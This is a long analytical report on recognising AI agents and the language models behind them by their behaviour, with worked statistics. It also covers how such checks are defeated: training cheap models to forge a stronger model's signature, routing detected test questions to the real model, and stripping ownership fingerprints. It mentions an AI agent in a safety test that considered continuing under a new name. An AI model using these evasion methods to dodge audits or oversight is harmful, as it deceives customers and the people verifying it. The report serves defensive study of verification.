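Impostors have got past employers' identity checks even though a legal identity is much harder to create than a Moltbook account. In April 2026 a US court sentenced two men who had helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies, using the stolen identities of at least 80 people. The scheme brought in over $5 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The men ran "laptop farms", where accomplices keep company laptops switched on so that workers abroad appear to be in the United States. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) describes another case involving more than 70 companies and about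 $3 million. In late September FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The FBI says that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, take part in interviews and verify false identities. An employer could therefore check a person's name, face and American address and still not know who was doing the work. An issuer that enrols AI agents could make the same mistake if a genuine company lent its name to somebody else's agent.

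## What does an agent's behaviour reveal about its identity?

An employer who has never met a remote worker can still notice that this month's reports read nothing like last month's. The supplier could similarly compare the purchasing agent's new messages with the past six months of orders, queries and complaints. Behaviour is good evidence of which language model is running, and weaker evidence of the instructions the buyer has given that model. It does little to distinguish between agents that have the same model and instructions.

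### Questions that expose the model

Agents are unreliable when asked which model they use. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports many wrong answers to this question. For example, openchat_3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT and Phi-3-mini that it was GPT-4, probably because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

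The LLMmap program identifies the model behind an application by sending the application a fixed list of questions and passing the replies to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples which model tends to give which replies. Even a wrong answer can identify a model if the model always gives the same one. Security testers have long identified a computer's operating system in much the same way, by sending it network messages and seeing how it responds.

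Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers similarly whatever instructions and settings its operator has chosen. A question about a delivery date fails both criteria. A question about the size of the model's training data works well because each model tends to make up a different answer. Harmful requests are also useful. For example, Mixtral-8x7B tended to restate the harmful task in its reply, while GPT-4o didn't. Some questions reveal little alone but a good deal in combination with others.

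LLMmap picked the right model out of 42 more than 95% of the time by asking eight questions. The models dated from 2024, and the classifier can name only models it has learned, although a second version can store the pattern of an unfamiliar model and recognise it later. An operator watching for such a test could also spot it, because a supplier, for example, has no ordinary reason to ask a purchasing agent about its training data.

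### Comparing two samples of text

Many companies rent their models from a hosting provider, which may have replaced the advertised model with a cheaper version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) shows how a customer can check for this by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution over possible answers.

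The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). Call this count *k*. If *y* and *y*′ are two independent answers from the trusted copy *P*, and *z* and *z*′ are two from the service *Q*, the maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

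where E means the average over many answers. In words, it is the average similarity among the copy's own answers, plus the average similarity among the service's own answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

Suppose that the trusted copy, asked to name a delivery day in one word, answers "Tuesday" 80% of the time and "Thursday" 20% of the time, while the service gives these answers 30% and 70% of the time. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. One answer from each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The discrepancy is

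0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50.

With a limited number of answers, the estimate is rarely exactly zero, even for a faithful service. The test therefore calculates the estimates that would be expected if both samples came from the trusted copy, and flags a service only if its estimate is in the top 5% of those estimates. As a result, it wrongly flags about one faithful service in twenty.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text. With an average of ten answers per snippet, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations they tried, such as compression or a hidden watermark. It did much worse on subtle changes. In a harder version that compares characters instead of tokens, the test always detected when GPT-4o mini replaced Llama 3.1 8B, but it detected a mildly compressed copy of Llama only 7% of the time, barely above its false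 alarm rate.

They then audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the model Meta had released, and some differed from it more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't show whether a provider cheated, compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings. But the results show that a company may be wrong about which model its own agent uses, so the supplier can't settle the question by asking the buyer.

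### One-word answers

Shorter answers can be enough to identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks models for a random number, colour, animal or city and counts how often each answer comes up. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked thirty times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

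To compare two models, Bruckner uses a distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Take two models with these invented answer rates:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 37 | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| 57 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

If *a* and *b* are the two models' rates for an answer and *m* is the average, the distance is

½ Σ *a* log₂(*a*/*m*) + ½ Σ *b* log₂(*b*/*m*),

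where each sum runs over all the answers. The first sum is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.21.

The second is log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.42, so the distance is about 0.31. The distance measures how much we learn, on average, from a single answer about which of the two models gave it. At 0 we learn nothing, and at 1 we can always identify the model.

Suppose Model A answers "42" half the time and Model B always does. A single "42" favours B by only 2 to 1. If fifteen separate conversations all produce "42", B is the far better explanation, because the probability of A doing this is (½)¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. A single "37" would rule B out.

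Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, for $34.44 in total. For a single question in one language, the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between different models' answers. Using all 40 combinations of question and language, he could set a pass mark that gave false acceptance and false rejection rates of 7.3% each. A pass was then about 13 times as likely from the genuine model as from a different one (a likelihood ratio of 92.7 ÷ 7.3). With eight combinations, which take roughly 120 one-word answers, both error rates were 10.6%.

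These figures come from favourable conditions, since both halves of each model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of providers. The average distance over all the questions had a median of 0.140 between the two halves of a model's answers, 0.227 between the same model at two different providers, and 0.463 between different models. So a change of provider alters the signature, but usually by less than a change of model. One exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which at one provider was 0.716 away from what was supposedly the same model at another.

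The method also placed Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, only 0.141 away from a freely available Qwen model. Two halves of one model's answers are about that far apart. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

The supplier would find this test hard to use. Bruckner asked each question in a fresh conversation with instructions he had written himself, whereas the supplier is talking to an agent that has the buyer's instructions and its own earlier answers in context. Fifteen requests for a random number in one conversation therefore wouldn't give fifteen independent samples, and a purchasing agent could reasonably refuse to answer them. Bruckner also left out models that can't answer without hidden reasoning first, which probably excludes many of the models that run agents today. The test is better suited to a buyer who wants to check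 its provider.

### Recognising the same instructions

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified models from ordinary conversation alone. They had one AI agent chat with others about customer service, negotiation and similar topics, which is much closer to what the supplier and the buyer's agent do all day. From a few turns, a fairly simple classifier used features such as word choice, punctuation and reply length to identify which of six models was replying, with 98% accuracy. Even GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of the same model, could be told apart with 95% accuracy.

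The next step is to recognise the system prompt, the hidden instructions that turn a general-purpose model into a purchasing agent, for example. The researchers trained a classifier to tell two known prompts apart, and it was right 91.4% of the time on average. It could distinguish a prompt from a short summary of it almost perfectly, but accuracy fell below 80% when one prompt was a paraphrase of the other. This approach also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for every combination of model and prompt, and a supplier won't have these for an impostor it hasn't met.

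White and colleagues therefore trained another program to judge whether the same agent took part in two conversations. They used fifteen system prompts for training and five new ones for testing. The conversations in each test pair covered the same topic and the agents ran on the same model, so only the system prompts could differ. The supplier needs this comparison if the thief has rented the same model as the buyer but doesn't have the buyer's system prompt.

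The program reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.768, which rose to 0.943 when it could use 50 conversations from each agent. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a random pair of conversations from the same agent a higher score than a random pair from different agents. Guessing would produce 0.5.

The supplier has only one pair of conversations to judge, an old one and a new one, and must choose the score at which to accept the new one as genuine. An AUC of 0.768 doesn't mean that 76.8% of such decisions are right. White and colleagues report results at two acceptance thresholds, from which the likelihood ratios can be calculated.

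| | One conversation per agent | 50 conversations per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent recognised | 36.7% | 76.1% |
| Different agent accepted | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3.9 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.70 | 0.26 |

With one conversation per agent, the supplier would turn the genuine agent away nearly two-thirds of the time. Failing the test would also be weak evidence, lowering the odds that the agent is genuine only from 4:1 to 2.8:1. The test is useful with fifty conversations per agent, but the supplier would need that many from the suspect as well as from its own records.

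The method also worked outside the laboratory. It reached an AUC of 0.867 on the chat assistants of five airlines, with names, destinations and flight details removed or replaced, and 0.927 when given more conversation. On conversations with suspected scammers it reached 0.96, but this fell to 0.81 (0.87 elsewhere in the paper) once the researchers removed messages that the scammers had repeated word for word. A good part of the initial success therefore came from recognising a reused script, which is useful for catching scammers but doesn't require a sophisticated test.

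This kind of recognition doesn't require the agent's consent. If a household assistant uses a separate key for each shop so that the shops can't track its owner, an unusual set of instructions might still let them link its conversations. White and colleagues acknowledge the danger and want the technique restricted to commercial services and suspected large-scale abuse.

### Profiles of a particular agent

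Two agents with the same model and instructions may still do different work. In an October 2026 proposal, Ramil and colleagues define a behavioural fingerprint as a function, Φ(agent, *W*), that returns a list of measurements of the agent over a time window *W*. For a trading agent over 30 days, it might return a 95th-percentile response time of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 3% and an average trade of $5,000.

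A verifier compares each measurement with its normal value and raises an alarm if any of them is too far off. In the paper's example, the agent's response time is normally 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15. The limit is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a reading of 280 sets off the alarm and one of 230 doesn't. The paper proves that the check will catch a swapped model if the swap moves at least one measurement beyond its limit, which is close to restating the rule. It contains no measurements of real agents, so how often a real swap would do that remains an open question.

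Ramil and colleagues suggest monitoring more kinds of behaviour to make evasion harder. That has a cost, because every extra measurement can also raise a false alarm. If a normal measurement strays beyond three standard deviations 0.27% of the time, the chance that at least one of twenty independent measurements does so is

1 − 0.9973²⁰ ≈ 5%.

The supplier could compile a profile like this from its own records, but most of the entries would describe something other than the agent.

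| What the supplier could measure | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|
| How often the agent declines a request | The model and the buyer's instructions |
| How long it takes to reply | The model, its provider and how busy the servers are |
| Which pages of the ordering portal it uses, and in what order | The agent's instructions and tools |
| The size and timing of its orders | The buyer's business |

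The last row is probably the most stable, because a food company needs roughly the same number of boxes whichever model orders them. It could help the supplier recognise the buyer's account after the buyer changes its model. But the orders might also hardly change if the buyer replaced its agent with an entirely different one.

Ramil and colleagues note that a short window produces false alarms and a long one delays detection. A long window can also hide a single fraud. Suppose the agent places 60 orders in a month at an average of €5,000, and a thief then adds one for €20,000. The average rises to about €5,250, too small a change to stand out, so the supplier has to examine individual requests as well as averages.

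### An agent disguised as a browser

Automated visits can form a recognisable pattern even when no single visit looks odd, as a case from Cequence, reported by Help Net Security, shows. The day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, a new stream of automated visits began reaching a large telecoms company's website. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts. They all presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser.

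The speed of a browser update revealed the agents. The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but in this stream its share went from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours. An operator that runs thousands of browsers in the cloud can update them together.

If customers updated at a steady rate over the two weeks, roughly 14% had the new version after two days. For a visit at that point, the new version had a likelihood ratio of about 7 (98 ÷ 14) in favour of the automated stream. Two weeks after the release, nearly everybody had the new version and the ratio was close to 1, so the signature was informative for only a few days.

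The update pattern also showed only that a single operator was probably behind the visits. It could not distinguish one customer's agent from another's or confirm that the traffic came from the newly launched product, although the timing makes that plausible. Cequence classified more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

A program that opens command windows and controls a browser might be an agent or a developer's ordinary script. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers, looks for programs that do these things and also connect to a language model service, because neither behaviour alone shows that a program is an agent.

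### Does variable output rule behaviour out?

The experiments on models also bear on Otsuka and colleagues' objection that an agent's behaviour varies too much to identify it. If a model answers "42" half of the time, any single answer is unpredictable, but there is about a 96% chance that it will give that answer between 40 and 60 times in 100 separate conversations. Bruckner found direct evidence of this stability in the small distances between two halves of the same model's answers.

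*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) raises the more serious objection that small changes to a question or its context can alter a model's answers unpredictably. Most of the evidence for stable signatures comes from tests that held the context fairly constant. In their main test, White and colleagues compared only conversations on the same topic. Bruckner calls his method robust to paraphrased questions, but he left testing this for future work. An older analysis of writing style, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), found that models from one family produce similar-sounding text, and that a model's fingerprint depends partly on the kind of text it is writing.

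Otsuka and colleagues are partly right. Checking an agent at one moment is incomplete, because the operator can change the agent's configuration afterwards (a later section deals with signatures that drift). They also favour anomaly detection that would revoke a hijacked agent's credential, which is consistent with their scepticism if behaviour serves only as an alarm. An alarm has to detect that an agent is behaving differently from before, which is easier than showing that no other agent behaves the same way.

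### What the supplier can conclude

Suppose that 40% of the agents that deal with suppliers run on the same model as the buyer's, and that the supplier has a test of the model with error rates of 7%. A thief who hasn't tried to match the buyer's model happens to use it 40% of the time. He then passes with probability

0.4 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.07 ≈ 0.41,

while the genuine agent passes with probability 0.93. The likelihood ratio of a pass is only about 2.2. If the buyer used a model with a 2% share of the market, it would be about 11. The test itself is equally accurate in both cases, but a match with a popular model is less informative, just as it says little about a burglar that he wore a common make of shoe. And if the thief knows which model the buyer uses and rents it, the likelihood ratio is 1.

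The instructions offer a better chance of telling two firms apart, unless both bought the same ready-made purchasing agent from a software vendor. Their agents might then differ in little more than the company name and a spending limit. White and colleagues had difficulty with paraphrased prompts, which suggests that the supplier would struggle to tell the two agents apart by style. The firms' orders would still differ, but they would also differ if human clerks placed them.

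The supplier also has very little text to compare, because the request for a new bank account is one message. In one of White and colleagues' tests, the program was given only the first reply from each agent. It matched 36% of the pairs that came from the same agent and about 13% of the pairs that came from different agents, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. The supplier could get more text by continuing the conversation. With three replies from each agent, the program matched 85% of the same-agent pairs but also about 24% of the different-agent pairs. These tests used a single small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and compared similar kinds of text. The supplier would be comparing a message about banking with months of messages about boxes, and nobody has tested how much less accurate the program would be in that case.

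A copy of the agent started from stolen files would pass any such test. The genuine agent would also pass after hidden text had redirected it, since only its request would be out of character.

The request's strangeness hardly changes the odds of fraud, because an honest request would be about equally unusual. The supplier's software might well flag it, since the agent has never asked to change a bank account in six months, but a company that really has changed banks would also be asking for the first time.

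## How can a behavioural signature be forged, blurred or broken?

A behavioural signature is useful to the supplier only if the buyer's agent keeps behaving in much the same way and nobody else learns to behave like it. An impostor can forge another agent's signature by reproducing it. An agent can evade recognition by hiding its own signature. The genuine agent can also drift, meaning that its behaviour changes and no longer matches its own record.

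The supplier has to worry about forgery, which causes false acceptances, and drift, which causes false rejections. A thief posing as the buyer's agent would gain nothing from evasion, since an agent that matches nothing on file fails the check. Evasion matters to people who trace abuse, such as a website looking for an agent it has already banned or a developer looking for a stolen copy of its model. It would have helped the agent in the AI Security Institute's test that considered continuing under a new name.

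### Forging the signature of a better model

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes GhostPrint, an attack that a hosting company could use to try to pass its customers' tests while secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The attack assumes that the company knows how the customer's test works and what kind of question it uses, but not the exact questions. The company trains the cheaper model on the advertised model's answers to questions of that kind, favouring the imitations that do best on a copy of the test that it builds itself.

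The attack relies on two weaknesses. Tests tend to ask a narrow range of questions, and they tend to judge the answers with a small, cheap classifier. Zhang and colleagues analyse the first weakness for a single layer of a model. Let *R* be the difference between the strong and weak models' weights in that layer, and suppose that cheap training can correct the difference in only *r* directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how much the test's questions vary in each direction, from the most to the least, the best achievable average squared error is at most

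‖*R*‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where ‖*R*‖ is the most that the difference can stretch any input. The experiments used *r* = 16. If 95% of the variation in the questions lay in the first 16 directions, the training could therefore bring this limit down to 5% of its original value. A classifier that looks at only a few features of an answer causes a similar problem, because the forger has to get only those features right.

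The theorems also show that training of this kind can't close the gap for every possible input, so a customer who could test every input would find a difference. Real models have many layers, so the theorems help explain why forgery is feasible but can't predict how often it will succeed.

Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Microsoft's Phi-3 to pass as larger versions of the same models. They tested the imitations against LLMmap, Model Equality Testing and LLM-idiosyncrasies, a classifier that works from replies to ordinary chat questions. The ranges below cover the three pairs of models, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from the pass rates.

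| | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model passes before training | 4–12% | 7–29% | 7–43% |
| Weak model passes after training | 76–95% | 59–71% | 23–60% |
| Genuine strong model passes | 81–92% | 77–99% | 97–100% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass before training | 8–20 | 3–14 | 2–15 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass after training | about 1 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.6–4.3 |

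The forgery was essentially complete against LLMmap, which identified the small Gemma model as the large one 95% of the time, more often than it correctly identified the large one (92%).

The results for Model Equality Testing need more caution because the researchers gave it only ten answers to one question, to keep its cost closer to that of the other tests. With so little data, the small Phi-3 model passed 43% of the time before any training, so much of its 60% pass rate afterwards is due to the weak test rather than good forgery. Each percentage also comes from only 30 repetitions.

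The figures after training also favour the forger, because Zhang and colleagues trained six versions for each pair of models and reported the best result on each test. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed Model Equality Testing only 13% of the time. Combining the training for all three tests in one model gave Gemma more balanced pass rates of 86%, 55% and 17%.

Imitating a model from another family was sometimes harder. A small Gemma model posing as a large Qwen2 never fooled LLMmap, but it fooled LLM-idiosyncrasies 95% of the time. LLM-idiosyncrasies had probably learned to tell the two families apart by obvious features of style, which a model can be trained to copy.

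Learning to imitate the strong models did little harm to the weak models' performance. Scores on three standard benchmarks fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, and a few rose slightly. But the weak models remained less capable than the strong ones. After training, the small Gemma solved about 9% of a set of school maths problems, while the large one solved 50%, so a customer would get a model that writes like the large one but is much worse at maths.

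A thief who wants to pass as the purchasing agent rarely needs to forge its signature by training, because he can usually rent the same model as the buyer. Forgery by training matters if the buyer uses a private model that others can't rent. The method requires examples of the target's answers, and a thief who has read six months of the agent's correspondence has plenty. This work does not test whether those examples would be enough to forge the style of one company's agent, as opposed to a model.

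### Avoiding recognition

Some developers mark their models so that they can recognise a stolen copy. They might train a model to give an odd answer to an odd question, keep both secret, and later put the question to any service they suspect of running the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) examined ten schemes for identifying models, some of which look for natural quirks instead of adding a mark.

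The thief is assumed to have the model and know how the scheme works, but not to know the secret questions. He also has no other model of the same quality, or he wouldn't need to steal this one. He succeeds if the secret questions no longer identify the model and it still gives paying customers good answers.

By this measure, he could defeat eight of the ten schemes on every secret question. The other two failed on 94% and 65% of the questions, which doesn't quite support the paper's claim to have bypassed all ten completely. Nasery and colleagues trace the failures to four design choices:

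- Many schemes require the exact secret answer, so a small change to the model's output is enough to spoil the match.
- Models are often unusually confident about an answer that they have memorised, which gives away that it is secret.
- Some schemes use strings of apparent gibberish as questions, and a filter can pick these out.
- Some schemes leave a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. If the pattern also appears in ordinary replies, the thief can learn it and remove it.

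The most resistant scheme, at 65%, uses a statistical pattern of this kind. A developer can also loosen exact matching by accepting the secret answer anywhere in the reply. Unless the thief can tell which replies contain a secret, he then has to distort the output more, which makes the model less useful to his customers.

Hiding a signature is much easier than forging one. When Zhang and colleagues used one of these evasion methods to pass weak models off as the stronger model, it distorted the weak models' outputs without making them more like the stronger model's. The altered models passed Model Equality Testing at most 7% of the time, far less often than the weak Qwen2 and Phi-3 models did unaltered.

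How well evasion works also depends on what the evader knows. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, a method that uses 300 specially constructed prompts. Each prompt gives the original model a slight preference for one word over another, such as "cat" over "dog". A model derived from the original should share most of these preferences, unlike an unrelated model.

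Hu and colleagues took models derived from Llama 3 8B that LLMPrint had identified correctly, then retrained them to escape it.

| What the evader knew | Models still identified |
|---|---|
| The prompts, the word pairs and the settings | 0% |
| The method, the settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| The general idea only | 96.7% |

In the middle row, an evader who had never seen the secret word pairs still escaped five times out of six. This casts doubt on Hu and colleagues' conclusion that LLMPrint is strongly robust. They consider it unrealistic that the evader would know the opening instruction, "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", but they have published it, so an evader can know it whenever someone uses the method as described.

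### Using the real model some of the time

A dishonest provider can also mix answers from the real model with answers from a substitute. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a service that sent some requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the rest to a compressed copy of it. When the copy answered 20% of the requests, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance at detecting the substitution.

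The earlier example of delivery days shows why mixing is so effective. The trusted model answered "Tuesday" 80% of the time and the substitute 30% of the time, and the discrepancy between them was 0.50. If the service uses the substitute for only a fifth of its requests, it answers "Tuesday" with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

The discrepancy between the service and the trusted model is then

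0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.02.

Reducing the substitution to a fifth of its original level cuts the discrepancy to a twenty-fifth, because this measure depends on the square of the difference. The customer then needs far more answers to detect the substitution.

With enough answers, though, a customer can estimate the mixture. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use a test much like Bruckner's, in which a service repeatedly chooses from short lists of things such as letters, numbers or colours. In simulations with sixteen current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they estimated the share of substituted answers without knowing which model was the substitute. When half the answers were substituted, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers to each of five questions, and under 2 points with 500 answers to each.

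These estimates assume that the provider mixes the models at random. A provider could instead recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues describe this strategy without measuring it, but Zhang and colleagues tested a version of it for comparison. A small program detected LLMmap's questions and passed them to the strong model, while the weak model answered everything else. This raised the pass rate on LLMmap to between 35% and 70% without training the weak model. It did not change the pass rate on LLM-idiosyncrasies, whose questions resemble those of ordinary users.

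There are signs that real services substitute models. *KBF* (2026), another paper on testing these services, reports that some services it audited gave answers statistically inconsistent with the model they claimed to sell, mostly when that model was expensive and proprietary. Such a mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because an honest service can also fail such a test.

### When the genuine agent stops matching

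Miao and colleagues measured how easily a signature changes when the model stays the same. They changed the model's instructions or settings in 26 ways and compared the results with the original signature. Ideally, a very sensitive test would still pass the model about 95% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral instruction. Some of the same changes made the other three models tested fail often. DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the time when asked for a particular style or format of answer. GPT-6 Sol never passed after a larger change, such as a persona, a long piece of background text or an instruction to prefer certain options. The effects were erratic, and Claude and DeepSeek still passed every time after a few of the large changes.

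A purchasing agent has a persona, a long background text and strict rules about format. If the supplier compared its behaviour with a signature taken from the model without these instructions, the genuine agent would probably fail the check. The supplier would have to record the signature from the agent itself, and again whenever the buyer rewrote the instructions.

Compression also changes a signature, though how much depends on the test. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their compressed versions, and accuracy stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Yet when Hu and colleagues used LLMmap to trace compressed models back to Llama 3 8B, it recognised only a third of them. They were comparing LLMmap with a competing method on a task it wasn't designed for, but the result still shows that a change too small to affect one test can cause another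 to fail.

Further training is less disruptive if the test allows for it. LLMPrint recognised 87% to 96% of the models that other people had made by further training five original models, and it rarely mistook an unrelated model for one of these. The models it missed had often lost a good deal of general ability. But a buyer who replaced a model with its successor would look like an impostor under Miao and colleagues' test, which distinguished every pair of models they tried, including versions 5.2 and 5.3 of Z.ai's GLM.

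For the supplier, these results mean that a test sensitive enough to notice a cheap substitute will also reject the genuine agent after an ordinary upgrade. A more tolerant test like LLMPrint accepts a whole family of related models. That helps a developer find stolen copies, but it would also let in a thief who had downloaded another descendant of the same model.

The supplier could instead update its record of the agent gradually, but somebody who had taken control of the agent could then change its behaviour slowly enough to avoid detection. In the earlier example, an alarm went off if the agent's usual response time of 200 milliseconds changed by more than 45. If the supplier's software reset the normal value every week, an agent that became 40 milliseconds slower each week would never trigger the alarm, and after 13 weeks its response time would be 720 milliseconds. It is safer for the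 buyer to announce each change in a message signed with a key the supplier already trusts, though the supplier then depends on that key and not on the agent's behaviour.

### Do the defences stop a forger who adapts?

One defence is to keep the test questions secret and change them often. *KBF* generates new, harmless-looking questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model may repeat a characteristic mistake. The verifier can replace these questions when they become known. This works well against a provider that has a list of old questions and sends only those to the real model.

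Keeping the test questions secret works less well against a forger who trains a model to imitate the signature. Zhang and colleagues' forger never saw the exact test questions. For LLMmap, the forger trained the imitation on 640 of a set of 800 questions, and it then passed on others it hadn't seen. Keeping the word pairs secret didn't protect LLMPrint either. New questions of the same kind have similar answers, so learning the old answers largely prepares a forger for the new questions. Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because seeing many signed messages doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

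The verifier can switch to a different kind of question, and the forger then has to train again. Zhang and colleagues found that their imitations could learn a new test without forgetting the earlier ones. So the switch only delays the forger, and the length of the delay depends on when the forger finds out about it.

A behavioural signature is most vulnerable when its test questions are published. A provider can recognise the questions and pass them to the real model, or train the cheap model on the exact answers. An evader can reverse the preferences the questions measure, as the 0% for LLMPrint shows. Miao and colleagues print all five of their questions and acknowledge that they haven't dealt with services that recognise the test.

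But if a test is entirely secret, an honest provider that fails it may struggle to dispute the result, because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, nobody can check an audit properly unless the auditor discloses how it works. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method in advance, publish each set of questions after using it, and never use that set again.

#### More answers

Larger samples help only if the forger is still doing worse than the genuine model. LLM-idiosyncrasies accepted 98.8% of single replies from the large Gemma model and 58.5% of those from the imitation. If a customer asked ten questions and required all ten replies to pass, and if the results were independent, the genuine model would pass with probability

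0.988¹⁰ ≈ 89%,

and the imitation with probability

0.585¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

Asking more questions raises the likelihood ratio from 1.7 to about 190. This fails with LLMmap because the imitation passes each question slightly more often than the real model does, so more questions make the imitation look more genuine. The figure of 190 is also generous because it assumes that the results are independent, and an imitation may fail repeatedly on one subject and hardly ever on another.

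Model Equality Testing also improved with more data, detecting the Gemma and Qwen2 imitations when given 1,000 answers instead of ten. The paper contradicts itself about whether it detected all the Phi-3 imitations. Zhang and colleagues consider 1,000 answers too expensive for regular use, but the cost depends on how long the answers are. Miao and colleagues estimate that 250 very short answers cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced, so 1,000 such answers would cost less than 20 cents. However, they didn't try their test on a model trained to imitate another's choices. Their test also consists of five questions about picking from a list, and according to Zhang and colleagues' theorem, such a narrow test is easy to forge.

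None of this helps the supplier much, because it has only one conversation to judge.

#### Token probabilities

Some services report the probability the model assigned to each word, or part of a word, that it produced, which gives a tester much more information per answer. Hu and colleagues used these probabilities to check all 300 LLMPrint prompts in 14 seconds. Without them, they had to repeat each prompt 100 times, which took 28 minutes and was only slightly less accurate.

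Cai and colleagues consider probabilities stronger evidence than text, but they found that not all providers report them. In March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek reported probabilities for the 20 most likely options at each step, while Anthropic and Mistral reported none. The probabilities also come from the service being tested, so a dishonest service that recognises a test can run the question through the real model and return its answer and probabilities, or stop reporting probabilities altogether. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest using protected hardware that can prove which model is running.

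#### Ordinary work

The most promising test questions are ones the agent has to answer anyway. A provider that sends only these questions to the real model ends up using it for most of the work, which is what the customer paid for. A forger has to imitate the real model everywhere to pass them all, and cheap training can't do that.

Testing results is better than testing style. The large Gemma solved the maths problems 50% of the time and the imitation 9% of the time. If a customer sets ten of these problems and requires at least three correct answers, the real model passes about 94% of the time and the imitation about 5%, a likelihood ratio of 19. On LLMmap the same pair had a ratio of about 1. But the small Phi-3 solved 78% of the problems and the large one 86%, so even with a pass mark of eight the ratio would be only 1.4. Testing ability therefore works well against a forger who uses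 a much weaker model to save money, and customers have less reason to care about a substitute that is nearly as good.

That is good enough for a buyer checking its provider, because a substitute that does all the work equally well does little harm. But it doesn't help the supplier against a thief who has rented the buyer's own model.

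## How much certainty does combining the three kinds of evidence give?

A thief who rents the same model as the buyer can pass a test of behaviour, but he may not know about the abandoned draft order, and he probably doesn't have the agent's signing key. The supplier could ask for all three kinds of evidence before it changes the bank account. The certainty this adds depends mostly on whether one break-in can defeat several checks at once.

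### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Suppose that the checks have these pass rates, all of them invented:

| Check | Genuine agent passes | Ordinary impostor passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory questions | 90% | 1.8% | 50 |
| Credential | 99% | 0.99% | 100 |
| Behaviour | 80% | 16% | 5 |

If the checks fail independently, passing all three has a likelihood ratio of

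50 × 100 × 5 = 25,000.

In the earlier example, the odds that a request to change a bank account was genuine were 4 to 1. They would now rise to 100,000 to 1, and the expected loss on the €40,000 rebate would be 40 cents.

Independence means that an impostor who has passed one check is no more likely than any other impostor to pass the next. This is roughly true of strangers who guess, but not of a thief who has stolen the buyer's email archive, because the archive contains both the answers to the memory questions and hundreds of messages to imitate. The supplier may then have only the credential's ratio of 100 to tell the thief from the buyer.

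A thief who has taken over the agent's account, or the computer that runs it, is an even greater threat. He has the memory, the key and the instructions in one place and can have the genuine agent answer for him, so he passes all three checks exactly as often as the agent does.

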